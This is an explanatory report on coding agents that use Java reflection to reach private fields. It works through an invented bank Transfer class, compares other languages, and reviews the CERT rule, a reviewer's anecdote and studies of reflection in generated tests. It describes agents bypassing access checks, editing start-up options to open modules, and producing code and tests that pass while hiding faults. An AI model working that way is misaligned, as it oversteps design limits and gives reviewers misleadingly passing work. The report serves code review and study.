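# Reflection Workarounds in AI-Written Code and How Well Review Catches Them

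## Access rules, reflection and code review

A reflection workaround is code that uses reflection to reach another class's private data or functions. Reflection is a programming-language feature that lets a running program look up, read, change or call parts of itself by name. Programmers wrote these workarounds long before language models did. Coding agents, which are language models that read and edit a code repository and run commands over many steps, now sometimes write them too. Such code can compile, run and pass its tests while violating the design of the surrounding program, so a reviewer has to catch the problem.

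The problem is easiest to see in Java, because the compiler strictly enforces access rules and the standard library includes a way to turn them off.

### Classes, fields and access modifiers

A Java program consists mostly of classes, which are blueprints for objects. Dev.java's *Objects, Classes, Interfaces, Packages, and Inheritance*, a beginners' tutorial, uses a bicycle as an example of an object. The bicycle's fields hold its state (speed, pedal cadence and current gear), and its methods are the functions that act on that state. If the bicycle has six gears, the method for changing gear can reject any number below 1 or above 6. That rule holds only if no other code writes to the gear field directly.

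Access modifiers are keywords that control which code can use a field or method. Oracle's Java tutorial describes four access levels. Any code can use a `public` field or method, while only code in the same class can use a `private` one. With no keyword, a field or method is open to its own package (a named group of related classes), and `protected` adds subclasses in other packages. The tutorial recommends `private` unless there is a good reason not to use it.

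The compiler checks these rules before the program starts. Oracle's Java Language Specification calls accessibility "a static property that can be determined at compile time". Code that refers directly to another class's private field therefore won't compile.

Encapsulation is the practice of keeping a class's data behind its own methods. O'Reilly's *Data Hiding and Encapsulation*, from the handbook *Java in a Nutshell*, gives two reasons for it. The more important is that the owner of a class can rewrite its internals without breaking anyone's code if no outside code depends on them. *Thinking In Java* describes the alternative, in which a library's author can't tell which fields other people's programs use and so "can't change anything". The handbook's other reason is consistency. Fields often depend on one another, and a method can update all of them together, while outside code might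 change one without updating the rest.

*JEP draft*, a proposal for tightening the Java platform (Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold, 2023), gives the example of a class called `EvenCounter`. It has one field, `x`, which starts at zero, and methods that add or subtract two. The class is specified to keep `x` even. If `x` is private, a reader can confirm this in a few seconds by reading the class. If `x` is open, the reader has to check every line of the program in case one sets `x` to 3. Pressler and colleagues call these local and global reasoning. Code review depends heavily on local reasoning, since a reviewer usually reads only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code.

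### What reflection is for

Reflection here means a programming language feature, not a language model's review of its own answer. *Reflection Means Hidden Coupling* (2022) lists Java, Python, PHP and JavaScript among the languages that have it. In Java, a program can give the library a field's name, such as "balance", and get back an object that represents the field. Calling `setAccessible(true)` on that object suppresses the access check. OpenJDK's official documentation, *Class AccessibleObject*, describes this as meant for applications that store objects, for example through serialization. Java's module system, added later, can block such calls from outside a module.

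Serialization, which turns objects into text or bytes and back again, shows why reflection exists. A serializer's developer cannot write code for classes that other people have not yet written. Public Object (2016) describes how Moshi, a library from the payments company Square, examines a class once by reflection, builds a converter for it, and then reuses that converter. Dependency-injection frameworks, which create a program's objects and connect them, need reflection for much the same reason. So do debuggers, which must display private fields, and test tools that find and call a class's methods automatically; Dev.java's *Introducing the Reflection API* lists both.

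Outside such tools, the case for reflection is weak. Pressler and colleagues consider `setAccessible` and similar features essential to a fairly small number of libraries, frameworks and tools, and say that application code rarely uses them directly. *Don't use Reflection*, a written coding convention for server-side Java, accepts reflection in frameworks but forbids it in ordinary application code for three reasons. Mistakes that the compiler would have caught surface only when the program runs. Refactoring tools, which rename or move code across a project, can miss a field that other code looks up by name. And someone may delete a method that appears to have no callers but is called through reflection. Reflection in application code is therefore legal but usually unidiomatic, meaning that it is not what an experienced Java programmer would write for the task.

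Even legitimate uses of reflection can break a class's guarantees. Pressler and colleagues point out that a serializer that writes directly into `EvenCounter`'s private field will produce an odd counter whenever its input contains an odd number. The serializer works as intended, but it bypasses the only code that keeps the counter even.

### An access modifier is not a lock

An access modifier such as `private` organises code by setting which parts of a program may use which other parts. Beginners often mistake `private` for a security measure because it sounds like one. Whether a particular person or account may carry out an action, such as withdrawing money, is decided by an authorisation check while the program runs.

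*What Mother Never Told You about Java*, a teaching program from Hofstra University, includes a bank account whose balance is private. Code in another class uses reflection to change the balance from 1,000 to zero. It then calls a private prize-awarding method 100 times, adding 10,000 each time, which brings the balance to a million. This code was already part of the program, so nobody had to break in. The stated lesson is that `private` "was never about security", and that protecting an account takes passwords and encryption. Seacord (2017), in *Accessing Private Fields Outside of Classes in Java*, a paper for the security firm NCC Group, is more guarded. He writes that access modifiers clearly serve software design but that how they improve security is less clear, though reading private fields could leak passwords or keys and writing to them could break a class's rules.

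Access rules and security sometimes overlap. In a mailing-list discussion of OpenJDK's *JEP draft*, participants considered a sensitive method that other code is supposed to reach only after a check called `isAuthorized`. Reflection can call the method directly and skip the check. One participant answered that such code would simply be a bug. In another message on the OpenJDK list, a participant warned against confusing integrity (the assurance that code keeps to its specification) with security, and said that correctness connects them. That seems the right way to think about workarounds in AI-written code. Most of them threaten correctness and later maintenance, and a few also open a security hole because the private method sits behind a permission check.

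### How an agent's change reaches the code base

A coding agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the request "fix the failing tests" into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In a compiled language the agent also compiles, and compiler errors go back into the model's input just as test failures do. The loop repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another command, so the agent itself decides when to stop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle for Codex. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes what comes back to the user as "something it believes works".

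On each iteration, the agent gets a definite pass or fail from the compiler and tests, but no such result for whether its code follows the project's design. It can learn the design only from the code it happens to read and from any context file, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in which a team writes down its conventions.

The finished change typically goes into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others examine before it joins the main code. Automated systems first compile the code and run its functional tests, which check whether it produces the required behaviour. Many projects also use static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, to flag suspicious or forbidden patterns. Then one or more reviewers, human or automated, read the changed lines and may ask for revisions. Finally, a maintainer merges or rejects the change.

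### Four meanings of "it works"

When developers say that a change works, they may mean that it compiles, passes its tests, is correct, or fits the design. Suppose an agent has to restore an `EvenCounter` to a value saved in a file. The class has no method for setting a value directly, so the agent writes code outside the class that sets `x` by reflection.

The code compiles because the compiler treats the reflective line as an ordinary library call with a string argument. It also passes if the test saves a counter at 6, restores it and checks for 6. But a file containing 7, which the test never tries, produces an odd counter and violates the class's requirement that the counter be even. The agent could make the code behave correctly by rejecting odd numbers before writing. The code would still not fit the design, because a second place in the program would write to `x`, and the owner of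 the class could not rename or replace the field without finding that code. A `restore` method inside the class, with the check in it, would have compiled, passed the test, behaved correctly and fit the design.

The same gaps appear in real projects, though this example doesn't involve reflection. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue with duplicate database results in Django, a Python web framework. An early patch that called a function named `distinct()` passed every test and was merged. Developers later removed it because it mishandled duplicates on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three possible solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, its patch also used `distinct()` and passed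 every test.

The tests in that case missed a fault in behaviour, whereas a pull request to Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, had a fault in its design. According to *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the contributor wanted to leave certain extra fields out of the output under some conditions. The first version did this by changing a public interface that other people's code relied on. A reviewer said that the change would break existing users' code and suggested adding a parameter, which the contributor did. He and colleagues note that separate tests could check that the fields were omitted and that the interface stayed compatible, and that a patch could pass the first test but fail the second.

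The reviewer's requirement is a design constraint, meaning a project's requirement on how a change is built, beyond what the change must do. Yu and colleagues take their definition from the engineering standard ISO 29148, which defines these constraints as limits on a designer's options. One of their examples is a convention that certain methods always pass errors up to their callers instead of handling them. Projects seldom write such constraints down. They come up in review comments, where one remark may combine several constraints or a single constraint may be spread over many discussions. A `private` keyword is unusual among design constraints because it is in the source code, where the compiler can enforce it. Reflection bypasses that enforcement, but the constraint still applies, so someone has to remember it.

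### The question and the evidence

At least one reviewer has reported finding AI-written code that used reflection to bypass an access rule. Such reports can't show how likely review is to catch these workarounds when the code compiles and passes its tests, because the ones nobody notices go unreported.

There is disagreement about whether people should keep reviewing code at all. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can displace human review, partly because of their record on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. The best agents resolved more than 70% of these issues by late 2025. But SWE-bench grades patches by running tests, and the Django issue above is one of its tasks. High scores are good evidence that agents can write code that passes tests, but little evidence that they design it well. The paper also cites agents' abilities as reviewers,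 which are more relevant but need separate experiments.

There is little evidence on reflection itself and much more on agents breaking other design constraints, but that evidence applies to reflection only by analogy.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Language rules | Whether a workaround can compile and run, and under what conditions |
| First-hand reports | That workarounds happen, though not how often |
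| Counts in generated code | How often models write reflection, though not whether a given use was justified |
| Experiments on coding agents | How often code that passes its tests breaks a known design constraint |
| Experiments on reviewers | What share of known faults people and automated reviewers find |
| Pull-request records | What reviewers object to and what maintainers merge, but not the faults that everyone missed |
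| Tests of written rules and automatic checks | Whether an instruction or a tool reduces the number of violations |

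## What language rules allow, and why the workaround seems to work

Suppose a bank's program has an `Account` class with two private fields: a balance of 100 and a hold of 30 for a card payment that has not yet cleared. The public method `available()` subtracts the hold from the balance and returns 70, the amount the customer can spend.

```java
public class Account {
    private int balance;
    private int hold;

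    public Account(int balance, int hold) {
        this.balance = balance;
        this.hold = hold;
    }

    public int available() {
        return balance - hold;
    }
}
```

A developer asks a coding agent for a `Transfer` class that approves a payment if the account has enough money. The agent's first attempt compares the payment with the `balance` field.

```java
public class Transfer {
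    public boolean approve(Account account, int amount) {
        return amount <= account.balance;
    }
}
```

The compiler rejects this with the message "balance has private access in Account". (A bug report on OpenJDK's tracker shows the same wording for another class.) The example is invented and based on Java's rules rather than on observed agents, so it can show how a reflection workaround succeeds and fails, but not how often agents write one.

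### From compiler error to running code

The agent's second attempt gets the same number by reflection.

```java
import java.lang.reflect.Field;

public class Transfer {
    public boolean approve(Account account, int amount)
            throws ReflectiveOperationException {
        Field field = Account.class.getDeclaredField("balance");
        field.setAccessible(true);
        return amount <= field.getInt(account);
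    }
}
```

`getDeclaredField("balance")` finds the private field, but calling `getInt` on the returned object at this point would throw an `IllegalAccessException`. After `setAccessible(true)`, which affects only this `Field` object, `getInt(account)` reads 100, and a payment of 90 goes through even though the customer has only 70 to spend.

In the first attempt, the compiler found that `balance` was an `int` and that `Transfer` was not allowed to access it. In the second, it checked that `Account` exists, that `getDeclaredField` accepts a string, that `getInt` returns something comparable with `amount`, and that the method deals with the exceptions these calls can throw. The compiler treats `"balance"` as ordinary text, so the misspelling `"blance"` would also compile. The field's existence and type are now checked at run time, and whether `Transfer` may access it is no longer checked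 at all.

### Why the tests pass

A correct `Transfer` approves a payment of at most the balance minus the hold, but the generated one approves any payment up to the full balance. Their results differ only for payments above the available money but within the balance, from 71 to 100 in this example.

| Balance | Hold | Payment | Correct answer | Generated code | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
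| 100 | 0 | 90 | Approve | Approve | Pass |
| 100 | 0 | 110 | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | Approve | Approve | Pass |
| 100 | 30 | 150 | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |
| 100 | 30 | 90 | Refuse | Approve | Fail |

If the account has no hold, no payment of any size can expose the mistake. A person testing transfers would naturally set up accounts without holds, since holds seem to be a separate subject. Measuring test coverage doesn't help, because the first test in the table runs every line of `approve`.

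Tests can also repeat the mistake. If the agent writes them after writing `Transfer`, it may create an account with a balance of 100 and a hold of 30, and assert that a payment of 90 succeeds. That test passes and makes the bug a requirement, so a developer who later corrects `Transfer` will see the test fail and may well conclude that the correction was wrong. A generated test can even use reflection to read the expected value from the private field.

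Someone has to know what a hold is for to write the test that fails. In this program, that purpose is encoded in `available()`, the method the workaround bypassed.

### Hidden coupling

Two pieces of code are coupled when a change to one can require a change to the other. The compiler normally reveals coupling, because code that calls a removed public method no longer compiles. *Reflection Means Hidden Coupling* argues that reflection creates the most dangerous kind of coupling because it is hard to follow, find and remove.

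Suppose the owner of `Account` renames `balance` to `ledgerBalance`. A refactoring tool updates every reference inside the class, and the program compiles. `Transfer` still contains the string `"balance"`, so the next payment fails with a `NoSuchFieldException`. The reviewer of the rename had little chance of preventing this, because the changed lines were all in `Account` and all correct, and other classes aren't supposed to use a private field. The best time to catch the problem was weeks or months earlier, when `Transfer` was reviewed, although the code still worked then.

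An exception is at least noticeable. Java obliges the programmer to either declare this one or catch it, and catching it keeps the method's signature tidy:

```java
try {
    Field field = Account.class.getDeclaredField("balance");
    field.setAccessible(true);
    return amount <= field.getInt(account);
} catch (ReflectiveOperationException e) {
    return false;
}
```

After the rename, this version refuses every payment and reports no error. Tests that expect a refusal still pass. If the `catch` block returned `true`, the program would approve every payment.

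Some changes raise no exception. For example, if the owner starts storing amounts in cents instead of dollars and adjusts `available()` so that it still returns dollars, callers of `available()` are unaffected. But `Transfer` still finds a field with the right name and type, reads 10,000 cents as 10,000 dollars, and approves a payment of 9,000 dollars from an account with 70 dollars to spend.

This sort of dependency has forced Java's own developers to give the kind of warning that `private` is supposed to make unnecessary. Some programmers used reflection to change `modifiers`, a private field in Java's `Field` class. When the developers rewrote the internals of reflection for JDK 18 (the standard Java Development Kit), OpenJDK warned that such code might fail at run time and provided a temporary switch back to the old implementation.

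Hidden coupling can also cause false alarms. *Reflection Means Hidden Coupling* gives the example of a `Book` class whose test calls a private method, `name()`, by reflection. When a developer changes the method's return type from `String` to `StringBuilder`, the class still prints the same output, but the test fails. By the paper's reasoning, the test is at fault because it depends too much on the class's internals, and the same criticism applies to `Transfer`.

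### The idiomatic version

The ordinary way to write `approve` is shorter than the workaround:

```java
public boolean approve(Account account, int amount) {
    return amount <= account.available();
}
```

This rejects the payment of 90. It still works if the private fields change their names, types or units, and if someone renames `available()`, the compiler reports the line that needs updating.

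A more thorough design would give `Account` a `pay(amount)` method that checks that there is enough money and deducts the payment in one protected step. `Transfer` would then not need to read any amounts from `Account`. This would also fix a problem in the shorter version, where two payments of 60 arriving together could each pass the check against 70 before the program deducted either.

If `Account` had no suitable public method, somebody would have to add one. The owners of the class could then see the new use of their data and decide whether to allow it.

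### When Java refuses

Whether `setAccessible` succeeds depends on Java's modules. A module is a set of packages with a declaration of what outside code may use. The call always succeeds if the target class is in an "unnamed or open module", according to the method's documentation as quoted by LogicBig, a site of Java examples. When a program starts in the traditional way, from a list of folders and archives called the class path, Java puts all its classes in a single unnamed module. That module includes both `Transfer` and `Account`, so Java allows the call.

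The bank could instead put `Account` in a module of its own:

```java
module bank.accounts {
    exports bank.accounts;
}
```

The `exports` line lets other modules use the package's public classes and methods. Reflection on private fields also needs an `opens` line. Without one, a `Transfer` class in another module still compiles, but `setAccessible(true)` throws an `InaccessibleObjectException` before the code reads anything. If `Transfer` is in the same module as `Account`, the workaround still works.

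The person who starts the program can override the boundary with a command-line option, `--add-opens`. Pressler and colleagues want that decision to belong to the application's developer, who answers to its users. They don't count including a library as consent, because the developer may not know it is there or what it does. Their policy works well against a library that would otherwise take more access than it should have. It offers less protection against a coding agent that can edit the start-up script. Such an agent can write the reflective code and grant it access in the same pull request, although the added option would at least give the reviewer a second line to notice.

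#### The JDK's own classes

Java's developers have also closed off the JDK's internals in stages. *JEP 403*, a JDK Enhancement Proposal (Buckley and Reinhold, 2021), describes the last stage. From JDK 9, released in 2017, code on the class path could still use reflection on internals that dated from JDK 8, but doing so produced one warning. JDK 16 blocked this access by default. JDK 17 removed the single option that lifted this block entirely, although `--add-opens` still works for individual packages.

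Security was part of the reason, since some of these internals hold sensitive data such as cryptographic keys. One of Buckley and Reinhold's examples looks up a private field of `KeyStore`, a class that stores keys, and calls `setAccessible(true)`. Java now blocks the call and reports that the module `java.base` does not open the package `java.security`. An agent that tries this on the JDK gets a clear failure the first time the code runs, but the protection does not cover the bank's `Account`.

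Buckley and Reinhold also mention that some library maintainers had been telling application developers to ignore the earlier warnings. The same could happen with the next restriction, which so far consists only of warnings.

#### Final fields

A program should assign a `final` field only once. Since JDK 5, reflection has been able to overwrite such fields in ordinary objects, because libraries that rebuild saved objects needed to do so. In *JEP 500*, Pressler and Buckley (2025) call allowing this "a poor choice" in retrospect. Because such a field might be overwritten, nobody can rely on it when reasoning about a program, and the Java runtime can't safely treat it as a constant to make the program faster.

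JDK 26 prints a warning when code overwrites a `final` field by reflection. A future release will throw an exception instead, unless the application's developer has enabled the practice. *JEP 500*, a slide presentation by Buckley (2026), sets out three phases: warn by default, refuse by default, and remove the temporary option that controls this behavior. It gives no release numbers for the second and third phases. The same move from warning to refusal took three and a half years for the JDK's internals.

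The second phase has not begun. JDK 27 came out in September 2026. InfoQ's *JDK 27 and JDK 28* (2026) lists nine features for it, and none of them changes the default. Foojay's *Finally final* (2026), published on November 26, still gives "warn" as the current setting.

Even the final phase will not stop `Transfer`. Pressler and Buckley leave `setAccessible` unchanged and restrict only writing to `final` fields. `Transfer` only reads, and `balance` is not a `final` field anyway, since a balance has to change. The `EvenCounter` field `x` is not `final` either, so reflective code will still be able to set it to 7. Records, a compact kind of Java class for holding data, already have a similar restriction. *Module java.base*, EPFL's copy of the Java documentation, states that `setAccessible` can give read access to their fields but not write access.

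The new rule would matter if `hold` were `final` and an agent used reflection to set it to zero to get a payment approved. On JDK 26 or 27, the write succeeds with a warning, which doesn't fail a test. Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026), a notice to open-source projects, explains that Java prints this warning only once per module, so an application entirely on the class path gets one in total. If a library has already triggered it, the agent's code produces no new warning. Pressler and Buckley recommend running existing code with `--illegal-final-field-mutation=deny`, which applies the future behaviour now. A team that ran its tests this way would see the write fail if a test reached it.

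### Other languages

Java enforces `private` when it compiles a program and again when it runs one. To bypass the runtime check, the programmer has to disable it explicitly. Other languages differ on both counts, and some let outside code reach private data without reflection.

| Language and marker | Checked before the program runs? | Enforced at run time? | How outside code gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
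| Java `private` | Yes | Yes, unless `setAccessible(true)` succeeds | `getDeclaredField`, then `setAccessible` |
| C# `private` | Yes | For direct access, but not for reflection | `GetField` with `BindingFlags.NonPublic` |
| Python `_balance` | No | No | `account._balance` |
| Python `__balance` | No | No, though Python alters the name | `account._Account__balance` |
| TypeScript `private` | Yes | No | `account["balance"]` |
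| TypeScript or JavaScript `#balance` | Yes | Yes | No reflective route |

C# is the closest to Java. To read a private field, a program calls `GetField("balance", BindingFlags.NonPublic | BindingFlags.Instance)` and then `GetValue(account)`. The lookup returns nothing unless the call includes the `NonPublic` flag. C# has no counterpart to `setAccessible` or to Java's module boundary, so the program can then read the value straight away. The flag is explicit, so a reviewer can at least search for it.

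In Python, a leading underscore marks a field as private only by convention, so outside code can still use `account._balance`. Two leading underscores make Python store the field under a longer name that includes the class name, mainly to prevent clashes between a class and its subclasses. Outside code can't reach the field by its short name but can by the long one. A Python version of `Transfer` could therefore contain the same mistake on the first attempt, with no compiler error beforehand and nothing in the code that looks like reflection.

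TypeScript is JavaScript with types added, and it offers both a weak and a strong form of privacy. Its type checker rejects `account.balance` if the field is `private`, but accepts `account["balance"]` by design. The compiler then removes the `private` keyword, so the JavaScript that runs has an ordinary open property. JavaScript itself enforces the privacy of a field named `#balance`, and `account["#balance"]` looks for an unrelated property and returns `undefined`. An agent that needs the value has to use one of the class's methods or edit the class.

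Because of these differences, a count of reflective calls in AI-written code can include this workaround in Java and C#, but it will miss most of the Python and TypeScript equivalents, which may be a single underscore or a pair of brackets.

### The SEI CERT rule

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes the CERT secure coding standard for Java. Its rule SEC05-J forbids using reflection to reach classes, methods or fields that are not otherwise accessible, because reflection complicates security analysis and can easily introduce vulnerabilities. SEI rates the severity of violations as high and their likelihood as probable, and lists several analysis tools that detect them.

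SEI's main example differs from `Transfer`. A class has two private number fields, `i` and `j`, and a public method that sets `i` to zero. Another public method, `zeroField`, takes a field's name as text and sets that field to zero by reflection. Java checks the access rights of the code that makes the reflective call. Here the class itself makes the call, and it may use its own private fields, so the call succeeds without `setAccessible`. Any other class can then pass in `"j"` and zero a field that it has no ordinary way to change. SEI's solutions are to make `zeroField` private or to provide ordinary public methods that set each field to zero.

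SEI warns that this is hard to find in code review, because the field's name is in the attacker's code and not in the class under review. `Transfer` is easier to spot, since `setAccessible` and `"balance"` are a line apart. An agent could unintentionally make such access harder to spot, for example by moving the reflective calls into a helper called `readField(object, name)`. Each new use would then look like a normal method call with a string argument.

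Part of the rule is out of date. SEI treats `setAccessible` as less exposed to this attack because a Java component called the security manager could block it. JDK 24 permanently disabled the security manager, which leaves module boundaries as the main obstacle at run time. The rule also targets hostile code, whereas an agent's workaround is usually an honest mistake. Its central condition still applies, and `Transfer` violates it because `Account` has no public method that reveals the balance.

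Suppose, however, that `Account` had a public `getBalance()`. The reflective version would then satisfy SEI's condition, because the value would be available by ordinary means. A version that called `getBalance()` would need no reflection. Both would approve the payment of 90. An access rule doesn't determine which number is the right one to use. In the original example, it left `available()` as the only way for outside code to check funds, and that happened to be the correct method.

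### A serializer and the Transfer class

Read literally, SEI's rule also prohibits a serializer that copies private fields with no public methods. *Reflection Means Hidden Coupling* accepts that conclusion and recommends having objects write out their own data and never using reflection. Few Java projects could follow that advice, because so many depend on libraries that use reflection. There should be a way to accept a serializer and reject `Transfer`, even though both may call the same two methods.

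The clearest difference is that a serializer has to handle classes its developer has never seen, whereas the code in `Transfer` refers to `Account` by name and could have called the method it needed. Dev.java advises programmers to avoid reflection whenever they can do the job without it. By that standard, reflection is justified in the serializer but not in `Transfer`. For a reviewer, a quoted field name next to the name of a known class is a strong sign of a workaround.

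The two programs also use the value differently. A serializer saves the balance of 100 together with the hold of 30 and later restores both, so `available()` still returns 70. This works regardless of what either number means. `Transfer` read only one of the two numbers and based a decision about money on it.

Whether a class's author gave permission is a less reliable guide. Pressler and Buckley leave serializers a supported way to fill in `final` fields, but only in classes whose authors declared that they implement Java's `Serializable` interface. `Account`'s author gave no such permission for `Transfer`. But many serializers will process any class on the class path, whether or not its author expected that.

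Serializers still carry risks. Renaming `balance` can make old saved files unreadable, which is another case of hidden coupling, though developers who save objects to files generally expect it. A more serious problem is that a serializer can leave an object in an invalid state, as happened with the odd `EvenCounter`. Checks in a constructor, the code that normally sets up a new object, don't prevent this because, as Foojay explains, serializers usually allocate an empty object without running its constructor and then fill in the fields one by one. Attackers have exploited this by supplying data that builds dangerous combinations of objects.

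Some maintainers of these tools are now giving up the ability to write to `final` fields. The developers of Tentackle, a Java framework, removed it from their serializer altogether. They could have kept it for `Serializable` classes, which are exempt, but the serializer would still have bypassed constructors. According to Pressler and Buckley, most dependency-injection frameworks now do not set `final` fields and recommend passing values through the constructor. Application code has less need of reflection, so it would be odd to hold it to a lower standard.

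An application may need a value from a library class that has no public method for reading it and that the application's developers can't edit. They can ask the library's maintainers to add a method, but the release may be months away. Until then, reflection may be a reasonable stopgap if the code is in one place, has a comment explaining why it is there, and fails with an error when the field is missing. A test that looks up the field on every build would catch a rename when the team upgrades the library, before it affects any customer.

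## First-hand reports and counts of reflection in generated code

No one seems to have published a figure for how often language models use reflection to reach private data in production code, as opposed to tests. The direct evidence is one reviewer's account and some counts from automatically generated tests. Larger studies have measured design problems in generated Java, but with methods that would detect few reflection workarounds.

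### A workaround found in review

In a comment on an online forum, the reviewer described two classes that had to exchange data in a slightly complicated way. The reviewer expected one class to send the other a request object and get a response object back. Instead, the model wrote code that used reflection to read the second class's private data and then did that class's work itself, incorrectly. The invented `Transfer` class makes the same kind of mistake when it reads an account's balance and calculates what the customer can spend itself.

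The developer who submitted the code told the reviewer that he didn't fully understand it and wasn't familiar with reflection. He had tried it a few times and the model's unit tests had passed, so he thought it would be fine. The reviewer found that the tests were also wrong, and told him that the author of a piece of code shouldn't be the only person testing it, because the same wrong assumptions end up in the code and the tests.

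This is good evidence that such code gets written and that a developer may submit it without understanding it. It also suggests that a reviewer can catch such code by having a design in mind before reading it. This reviewer did, and saw at once that the code did something else.

The commenter is anonymous, posted no code, and named neither the model nor the programming language. They also think language models only appear to save time, which makes them more likely to post a bad example than a good one. Still, the story is technically plausible. A bigger problem is that the reviewer was astonished by what they found, and people tend to post about things that astonish them, so the case may not be typical.

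### An audit of internal APIs

Ben Congdon, an engineer whose team maintains internal software for other teams at his company, published an account in May 2026 of an audit he and a coworker did of the company's code. They found other teams' programs using his team's private APIs (the functions that software offers to other code) in ways his team had never intended. AI had written much of the code that did this. The account is about broken design rules in general and doesn't mention reflection.

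The programs had gained access to the APIs in two ways. Some of the APIs were open to a few partner teams, but the list of permitted callers was too coarse to keep everyone else out. Congdon calls these "private-by-obscurity" because their main protection had been that outsiders didn't know how to use them. A coding agent can work that out by reading the whole code base. Other APIs were properly private until somebody changed a single visibility setting in Bazel, a build tool in which each package declares which other packages may use it.

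In every case he had seen, the code worked and wasn't technically wrong, but it broke the intended layering and created dependencies that he expected to fail as the system changed.

Reflection bypasses an access rule but leaves it in place, whereas a visibility change removes the rule. An agent working in Java could do this by changing `private` to `public`. The code would then compile without reflection, so a count based on searching for reflective calls would miss the workaround, and a reviewer would have to notice one changed word. Congdon says that Bazel visibility changes often look harmless and can slip through in a large pull request, especially if the reviewer doesn't know the code base well. He adds that pull requests have been getting larger and their descriptions more polished, whether or not the changes are any good.

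Congdon describes himself as a fan of coding agents, which makes bias against them less likely, but he gives no count of the violations and doesn't name the models. He also notes in a footnote that AI authorship "isn't saying much", because AI now writes most code. If agents write 80% of a company's new code, they will account for about 80% of its violations even if they break the rules as often as people do. Showing that agents are worse would have required comparing the number of violations per change for agents and people.

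The forum reviewer caught the problem before the code was merged, while Congdon found his afterwards. Review therefore catches some of these cases and misses others, but two anecdotes aren't enough to estimate what proportion it catches.

### Reflection in generated tests

The only counts of reflection itself come from research on tools that write unit tests, which check one small part of a program, such as a single method. These tools often have to test a private method. They can either call a public method that uses it, which may take carefully chosen inputs, or call the private method directly by reflection.

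In *Navigating the Labyrinth*, Liao, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared their test generator, JUnitGenie, with five others on 2,258 methods from ten open-source Java projects. They chose methods that contain at least one branch and depend on code or data outside the method. In a footnote, they report how many tests from each of the other tools used reflection to call a private method. Dividing each count by the number of tests the tool generated gives the share of its tests that did so.

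| Tool | Language model? | Reflective tests of private methods | All generated tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | No | 338 | 3,398 | 9.9% |
| Randoop | No | 242 | 4,192 | 5.8% |
| ChatTester | Yes | 915 | 6,324 | 14.5% |
| CoverUp | Yes | 1,141 | 7,971 | 14.3% |
| HITS | Yes | 213 | 8,351 | 2.6% |

The researchers picked the methods, including private ones, and a sample with more private methods would have raised every share, so these shares don't measure how readily a model resorts to reflection. The figures also don't separate language models from older techniques. EvoSuite, which evolves its tests with a search algorithm, and Randoop, which combines method calls at random, both used reflection proportionally more often than HITS, which relies on a language model. The three tools that use a language model all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the gap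 between HITS and the other two must come largely from how each tool instructs the model and what code it supplies.

#### How JUnitGenie prescribes reflection

JUnitGenie, which also ran on GPT-4o-mini, determines when to use reflection instead of leaving that decision to the model. It first analyses the project's source code and records each method's access modifier. If a test can call the chosen method normally, the tool instructs the model to do that. If the method is private or otherwise inaccessible, the tool marks the call for reflection. It also finds the variables that determine which path the program takes through the method, and instructs the model to change any non-public ones by reflection. The model then writes the test. JUnitGenie compiles and runs it, and sends any errors back to the model for up to five rounds of repair.

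Liao and colleagues give an example from Apache Commons Codec, a library for encoding text. One path through the private method `conditionC0` requires another method, `contains`, to return false, which it does when its index is negative. JUnitGenie therefore has the model create an object of the class and call `conditionC0` by reflection with a negative index. The test reaches the intended line, but the class's own code may never pass a negative index.

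Private methods can contain bugs, and reflection lets a test call those methods without any change to the program. JUnitGenie's tests also uncovered four bugs that developers then fixed. Reflection does less harm in a test than in production code, because customers never run the test. But like the `Book` test described earlier, a reflective test can fail after a harmless rewrite, because it depends on the method's name and parameters.

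#### A case where a public method would do

The clearest published example of unnecessary reflection by a model is a test generated by HITS. It appears in *KTester* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the researchers' own rival tool. The paper prints tests from both tools for the `get` method of `Flat3Map`, a class that stores pairs of keys and values. The HITS test looks up the private field `size` by name, calls `setAccessible(true)` and sets the field to 1. The KTester test adds three entries with the public method `put` and then looks up all three.

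Li and colleagues object that the reflective version is harder to understand and that `put` could have set up the same state. The reflective version also has the problem illustrated by `EvenCounter`. A map's size should always match its contents, which `put` ensures. A test that writes to `size` directly can create a map that the real program could never produce, so its results for `get` may not matter.

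GPT-4o-mini wrote both tests, so the same model can write the test both ways. KTester had given it examples of how the project's own code uses the class, and had told it to respect the limits on access to the class's internals. One pair of tests isn't enough to tell which of these made the difference, or whether either did.

The counts by Liao and colleagues would also leave out this example, because they cover only tests that call a private method by reflection. `get` is public, and the HITS test used reflection only to prepare the object. The 2.6% in the table could therefore understate how often HITS used reflection for any purpose, and it excludes the cases where an ordinary method was available.

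The two research teams also describe EvoSuite differently. Li and colleagues write that it reaches private methods through public ones, while tools based on language models use reflection. Liao and colleagues counted 338 reflective tests from EvoSuite. These were only a tenth of the total, so both teams could be right if Li and colleagues were describing its usual behavior. Graduate students gave poor ratings to tests from UTGen, a tool built on EvoSuite. Li and colleagues think one reason was that when tests reach private methods indirectly, readers can't easily tell which tests a change to a private method would affect.

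### Tests written by people

Human programmers almost never do this. For *Private—Keep Out?*, Roslan, Rojas and McMinn (2024) ran 226,915 tests from 4,801 open-source Java projects and recorded every method that a test called directly. They traced the calls while the tests ran, so they could detect reflective calls as well as ordinary ones. They drew the projects from a list compiled in April 2023, and the average project had gone 43 months without a change when they collected the data, so people must have written nearly all of this code.

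In 28% of the study's projects, at least one test called a non-public method, meaning a private, protected or package-private one (package-private methods have no access keyword). The percentage is of projects, not tests. Most of these projects had tests that called package-private or protected methods, which Java lets a test in the same package call without any workaround. Java projects commonly put tests in the same package as the code they check.

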